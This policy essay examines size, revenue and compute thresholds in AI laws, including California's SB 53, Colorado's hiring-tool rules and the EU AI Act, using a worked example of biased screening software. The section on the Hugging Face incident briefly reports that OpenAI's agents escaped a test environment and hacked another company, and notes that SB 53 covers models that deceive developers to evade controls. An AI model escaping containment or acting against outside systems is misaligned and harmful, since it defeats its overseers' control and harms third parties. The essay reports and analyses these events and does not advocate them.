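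There is some evidence that large developers want rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to US senators that a new agency should license the most capable AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money would not go to elections. By Gage's count, super PACs that favour tighter AI rules spent $44.4 million in the 2026 elections, while the opposing network that includes Leading the Future spent $27.9 million, though much of the $44.4 million came from groups with no connection to AI companies.

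However, the charge doesn't fit the rules that states have actually passed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In the invented example, a threshold like that would keep the small rivals in the market, so the giant would pay €10 million without gaining an advantage over them. Altman also told the senators that new laws should not hold back smaller companies. A developer that wanted to shut out small rivals would have strong reason to oppose such thresholds.

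Large companies have also spent heavily on fighting rules. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the EU's duties on general-purpose models, and the largest companies helped defeat the 2025 compromise in Colorado. If regulation entrenches incumbents, it should entrench OpenAI, yet its president, Brockman, spent $25 million opposing it. He may have acted on principle, or he may expect rules to hurt OpenAI more than protection from small rivals would help it. Neither explanation supports the charge that large companies favor regulation because it protects them from small rivals.

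A narrower version of the argument is more credible. Anthropic's serious rivals are laboratories that have raised a billion dollars or two and sell very little, not firms with 12 employees. If such a laboratory had to pay for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the cost would be a larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's. Anthropic could also gain if the law made its competitors take precautions that Anthropic already pays for. But a company that sincerely feared dangerous AI would want that too, so the motive can't be inferred from the donations alone.

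## What risks do size exemptions leave uncovered?

Size exemptions don't cover the risks from a small firm's product that reaches a great many people or seriously harms a few. Larger firms reach more people on average, so headcount is some guide to risk, but it is a poor one for software because a company can add thousands of customers without hiring anyone.

Lawmakers use three measures as stand-ins for risk, and each one misses something different.

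| Measure | Example | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount or revenue | Colorado's 2024 exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 staff | anyone with payroll or tax records | small firms with widely used products |
| Computing used in training | California's SB 53 | usually only the developer | capable models that took little computing to train |
| People affected | the top category of Britain's Online Safety Act | the company, with some outside estimates | severe harm to a small group |

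### Twelve staff and 500,000 applicants

Suppose the 12-person company that sells hiring software has 5,000 customers, each an employer with 30 staff. Each customer pays $400 and receives 100 applications a year, so the company has $2 million in annual revenue and its tool screens 500,000 people. Half of them are women, and for no reason connected with the jobs, the tool passes 20% of the men and 15% of the women. The women's pass rate is three quarters of the men's, and American regulators treat a rate below four fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign of discrimination.

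A single employer would see about ten men and seven or eight women pass the screening, a difference that looks like chance. A standard statistical test on its own applicants would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting the bias. Across all the employers, the tool turns away 12,500 women a year who would have passed at the men's rate. If the software company collected the results from its customers, it could quickly find the bias that each of them would probably miss.

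Suppose a law requires somebody to assess the tool for bias. Assessing it would cost the software company $50,000, while assessing its own use of the tool would cost an employer $2,000. For comparison, an engineering company with 300 staff has built its own tool and uses it to screen 400 applicants a year.

| Rule | Software company | Each of the 5,000 employers | Engineering company |
|---|---|---|---|
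| Deployers with under 50 staff exempt | assesses | exempt | assesses |
| Developers with under 50 staff exempt | exempt | assesses | assesses |
| Both exempt | exempt | exempt | assesses |
| Only developers of tools that screen over 10,000 people a year have to assess | assesses | no duty | no duty |

Exempting only small deployers works quite well. The software company pays $50,000, or 2.5% of its revenue, and could recover it by charging each customer $10 more. Exempting only small developers is the worst value for money. The 5,000 employers together spend $10 million, five times the software company's revenue, and nearly all of them miss the bias because each sees only 100 applicants.

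If a law exempts both the small company that makes an AI tool and the small businesses that use it, nobody has to assess the tool, even if it screens 500,000 people. A larger engineering company would still have to assess a tool that screens 400. The Republican bill that a Colorado committee rejected in August 2025 would have had this effect, because it exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees.

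A rule based on people affected puts the duty on the right company in this example, but it has drawbacks. If the engineering company's tool has the same bias, it turns away ten women a year and no one has to check for the bias. A developer may not know at launch how many people its product will reach. Legislators also have to decide whose applicants count, because if they counted each employer's applicants separately, none of the 5,000 employers would come near 10,000.

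Colorado's replacement law, which applies from January 2027, has no size exemption, but it doesn't require anyone to test the tool. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the software company must tell its customers about "known limitations" and known risks. A company that has never checked for bias has no known bias to disclose, so it has a reason not to check. The employers must send an explanation to every applicant they turn down after the tool influenced the decision. That would be more than 400,000 explanations a year, most of which the software could write.

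### Who is below the line?

A limit of 50 employees would exempt about 96% of American employers, judging by the Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses*, but those firms employ only about a quarter of private-sector workers. Both sides can therefore cite accurate figures, with opponents of the exemption pointing to the share of employers it covers and supporters to the much smaller share of workers.

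For a deployer exemption, the share of workers is more informative than the share of firms, because it is closer to the share of people whose applications or jobs are at stake. The share of AI-assisted decisions exempt from the rules is probably smaller still, since in the British figures for 2020, firms with fewer than 50 staff were less than a quarter as likely to use AI as large firms. For a developer exemption, neither number helps, because the number of people a developer employs is unrelated to the number its product is used to judge.

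Companies can also structure themselves to stay below a size threshold. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of their examples, Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. It then imported the cars with rear seats to avoid a tax on trucks, and removed the seats afterwards.

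Under a headcount limit, a company could do the equivalent by replacing employees with contractors or moving the AI product into a subsidiary with nine staff. The EU's rules on partner and linked companies block the use of a subsidiary but not the use of contractors. Yew and colleagues admit that there is little documented avoision of the AI Act so far. Their account of why companies would do this also rests partly on the disputed €400,000 and 17% cost figures, so the incentive may be weaker than they suggest.

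### Small operators, serious harm

Clearview AI is the clearest example of a small company with a very large reach. It copied billions of face photos from social media and other websites without asking, and sold police forces a tool to search them. When The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Clearview was a tiny start-up, but more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its app in the previous year. Louisiana detectives later relied on a Clearview match to have Randal Reid arrested for thefts in their state. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in a Georgia jail.

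The GDPR's main rules apply to firms of any size, so Clearview had no size exemption in Europe. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. But Clearview has no office in the EU and disputed that the law applied to it, so regulators have had difficulty collecting the fines even without a size exemption in the way.

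The AI Act now bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, whatever the firm's size, but it sets lower maximum fines for smaller firms. A company with €15 million in sales could face a fine of at most €1.05 million under the Act for this practice, compared with €20 million under the GDPR. The lower limit makes sense for a firm that misfiles its documentation, but much less for one whose whole business is the banned practice.

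The same problem affects "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Their operators are often small and hard to identify. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the people behind 16 such sites, which drew more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Victims have included schoolgirls whose classmates used the apps. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an EU-wide ban on nudifying tools, along with a ban on using AI to create child sexual abuse material. The nudifier ban applies to operators of any size, and exempting small ones would have made it nearly useless. However, the Act caps fines for a small operator with €2 million in sales at €140,000, so criminal law and orders to take the tool offline will probably matter more.

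Large companies can do the same harm on a bigger scale. In early 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, got it to produce sexualised images of real people. The best-known American lawsuit about hiring software is against Workday, which has many thousands of employees. Workday said in court filings that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software. These cases don't show that headcount is a good measure of risk, but they are a reason not to assume that small firms cause most of the harm.

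### A small forum and the Online Safety Act

Britain had this argument about websites before it came up for AI. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires nearly every site where users post content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. Sites in the top group, called Category 1, have extra duties, such as applying their own terms of service consistently and offering adults tools to filter out certain legal content, like posts that encourage self-harm.

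While the bill was in Parliament, peers changed it so that ministers could put a site in Category 1 because of its features and not only its size. They had in mind sites such as a suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in Britain. The regulator, Ofcom, still recommended thresholds based mainly on size, and the government adopted them in 2025. A site is in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly users in Britain and recommends content to them. The threshold falls to 7 million if users can also forward or share posts.

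Ministers argued that the Act required them to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads, which mostly means size. Charities, including the Samaritans, and bereaved families replied that this ignored Parliament's amendment. The critics have the better case, given the amendment's plain purpose.

Category 1 duties might not have done much about the forum. Filters for suicide content don't help on a site that people visit to find that content, and a duty to enforce terms of service achieves little if the terms allow the discussions. Encouraging suicide is already a crime, and the duties on illegal content cover sites of every size, so the dispute was about whether existing duties would be enforced as well as which duties the law should impose. Ofcom set up a team for small, risky sites, and in April 2025 it opened its first investigation under the Act, into a suicide forum.

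The threshold also worried the charity that runs Wikipedia, which feared it would be placed in Category 1 and have to offer identity checks to its volunteer editors. It challenged the thresholds in the High Court and lost in August 2025, although the judge left room for a later challenge.

### When compute thresholds miss large developers

The findings of SB 53 explain that California legislators chose a compute threshold partly to spare small companies. By late 2026 the threshold also excluded some models from Anthropic, a very large company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than the threshold's 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

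SB 53 counts the computing power used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training, as well as in the first run. Counting those stages doesn't bring the models back under the law, because Anthropic's figure already includes them, according to a clarification quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another commenter there pointed out that the claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well exceed the threshold.

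If one of Anthropic's models qualifies as a frontier model, the company remains a frontier developer in California. But nearly all the duties in the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), apply to particular models. The table shows the duties of a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | Model above 10^26 | Model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts at release | yes | no |
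| Publish summaries of risk assessments | yes | no |
| Follow a published framework for catastrophic risk | yes | no |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | yes | no |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | yes | encouraged, not required |

A developer whose models all stay below the line owes nothing, however much money it makes.

#### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both of the state's frontier AI bills, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing the stronger one.

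IT之家 reports that McCandlish gave a different explanation, saying the rules did not cover the incident because they relied on compute alone. If so, Wiener's original bill, SB 1047, might not have covered it either, because the bill used the same 10^26 compute threshold and added a minimum cost.

A lower threshold might not have been enough either, because SB 53 limits which incidents count as well as which models it covers. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by its results, such as injury, death or catastrophic harm. A break-in that hurts nobody qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

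#### Would a lower line catch start-ups?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That belief is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its rivals' data.

The small-business burden argument resurfaced as soon as a draft bill written by Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

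Sacks has a point that compute thresholds could reach smaller companies over time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price is falling. But a revenue test would address this objection. A law that covered models above 10^25 operations only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue would include the Claude models between 10^25 and 10^26 and exempt a start-up with $2 million in sales.

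Such a law would still not cover small developers. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If those algorithms spread, a laboratory with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as the largest developers' models were two years earlier, and both tests would exempt it. California's legislators expected this and left it for a later law.

When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must aim for tests that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate compute before training, but outsiders usually can't check it because the laboratories keep their figures secret. Outsiders can verify what a finished model can do, but nobody knows the result in advance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the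 early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

### The case for exemptions

The best argument for size exemptions is that regulators can't watch everyone. Colorado budgeted for two fifths of one extra full-time employee to implement its new law, or about 830 hours a year. Divided among the 5,000 employers in the example, all customers of a single software company, that is about ten minutes each. The same official could examine the software company properly in a few weeks.

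This is a good reason to put duties on the developer but a weaker reason to exempt firms just for being small. A regulator can choose its priorities without an exemption, and an exemption stops it from acting even on a convincing complaint. Supporters of exemptions can rightly answer that a law nobody enforces burdens only the honest firms, and the 5,000 assessments at $2,000 each would be a good example.

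Defenders also point out that general law still applies. Colorado's 2026 law leaves the state's discrimination law in force and rules out the use of an automated system as a defence. But the main federal ban on workplace discrimination covers only employers with 15 or more staff, although Colorado's discrimination law goes further. Someone who sues also needs evidence, and a woman whom the tool rejected at one employer has no way of knowing about the other 12,499.

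Colorado's inexpensive notice requirements help the general law work. Employers must, on request, tell a rejected applicant the system's name, version number and developer. Applicants to different employers could then discover that they had all been rejected using the same product. Exempting small employers from notices as well as assessments would remove that information and save them very little.

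Rules on large firms still protect people when an exempt small firm uses a large firm's system unchanged, such as a hairdresser with a booking chatbot. Defenders of size exemptions argue that small firms mostly use large firms' systems. But the rules leave a gap when the supplier is also small, as in the example, or when the small firm changes the product. Colorado's 2024 exemption addressed the second problem by excluding employers that trained the system on their own data.

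### Alternatives to a size exemption

Lawmakers who want to help small firms have other tools. The costs below are for the invented hiring tool.

| Alternative | Cost to the software company | Cost to others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption that lapses when the risk is high | $50,000 | little | firms have to judge their own risk |
| Duty on the upstream provider only | $50,000 | $10 per employer, if passed on | misses changes that customers make |
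| Shared templates | somewhat under $50,000 | one-time public cost of writing them | saves writing, not testing |
| Subsidised assessment, half paid by the state | $25,000 | $25,000 in public money | the state also pays for firms that would have coped |

The GDPR shows how hard it is to write an exemption that lapses under certain conditions. Under Article 30, an organisation with fewer than 250 employees doesn't have to keep records of how it processes personal data, unless the processing is likely to pose a risk to people, involves sensitive data such as health information, or is more than occasional. Paying staff every month is more than occasional, so almost every employer has to keep some records. In 2025 the Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and ending the exemption only when the processing is likely to pose a high risk. That design is better if firms can tell what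 counts as high risk, but this was the question that confused small companies most in the Commission's survey on the AI Act.

A list of uses avoids much of this confusion. If a law says that a small developer loses its relief when its product ranks job applicants or screens more than 10,000 people a year, the developer can check in a few minutes whether it still qualifies. Colorado's failed 2025 revision had a similar limit on the number of decisions. Firms would still look for ways around such a rule. Yew and colleagues expect some to have a person nominally make the decision so they can argue that the software only gives advice. Colorado's 2026 law partly guards against that by covering any output that ranks or scores applicants and has more than a trivial influence on the result. It does not cover a tool that only summarises applications for a human reader.

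Upstream duties cost less per customer when a product has many customers. A $50,000 assessment adds $10 to each bill if the product has 5,000 customers, but $12,500 if it has four, and the software company may then lose the sale. Subsidies therefore make the most sense for products with few customers. Offering them to everyone would be expensive. Paying €20,000 towards an assessment for each of the 7,000 smaller EU firms that the Commission expected to gain from simpler quality management would cost €140 million, about half the lowest estimate of companies' annual savings from the 2026 amendments.
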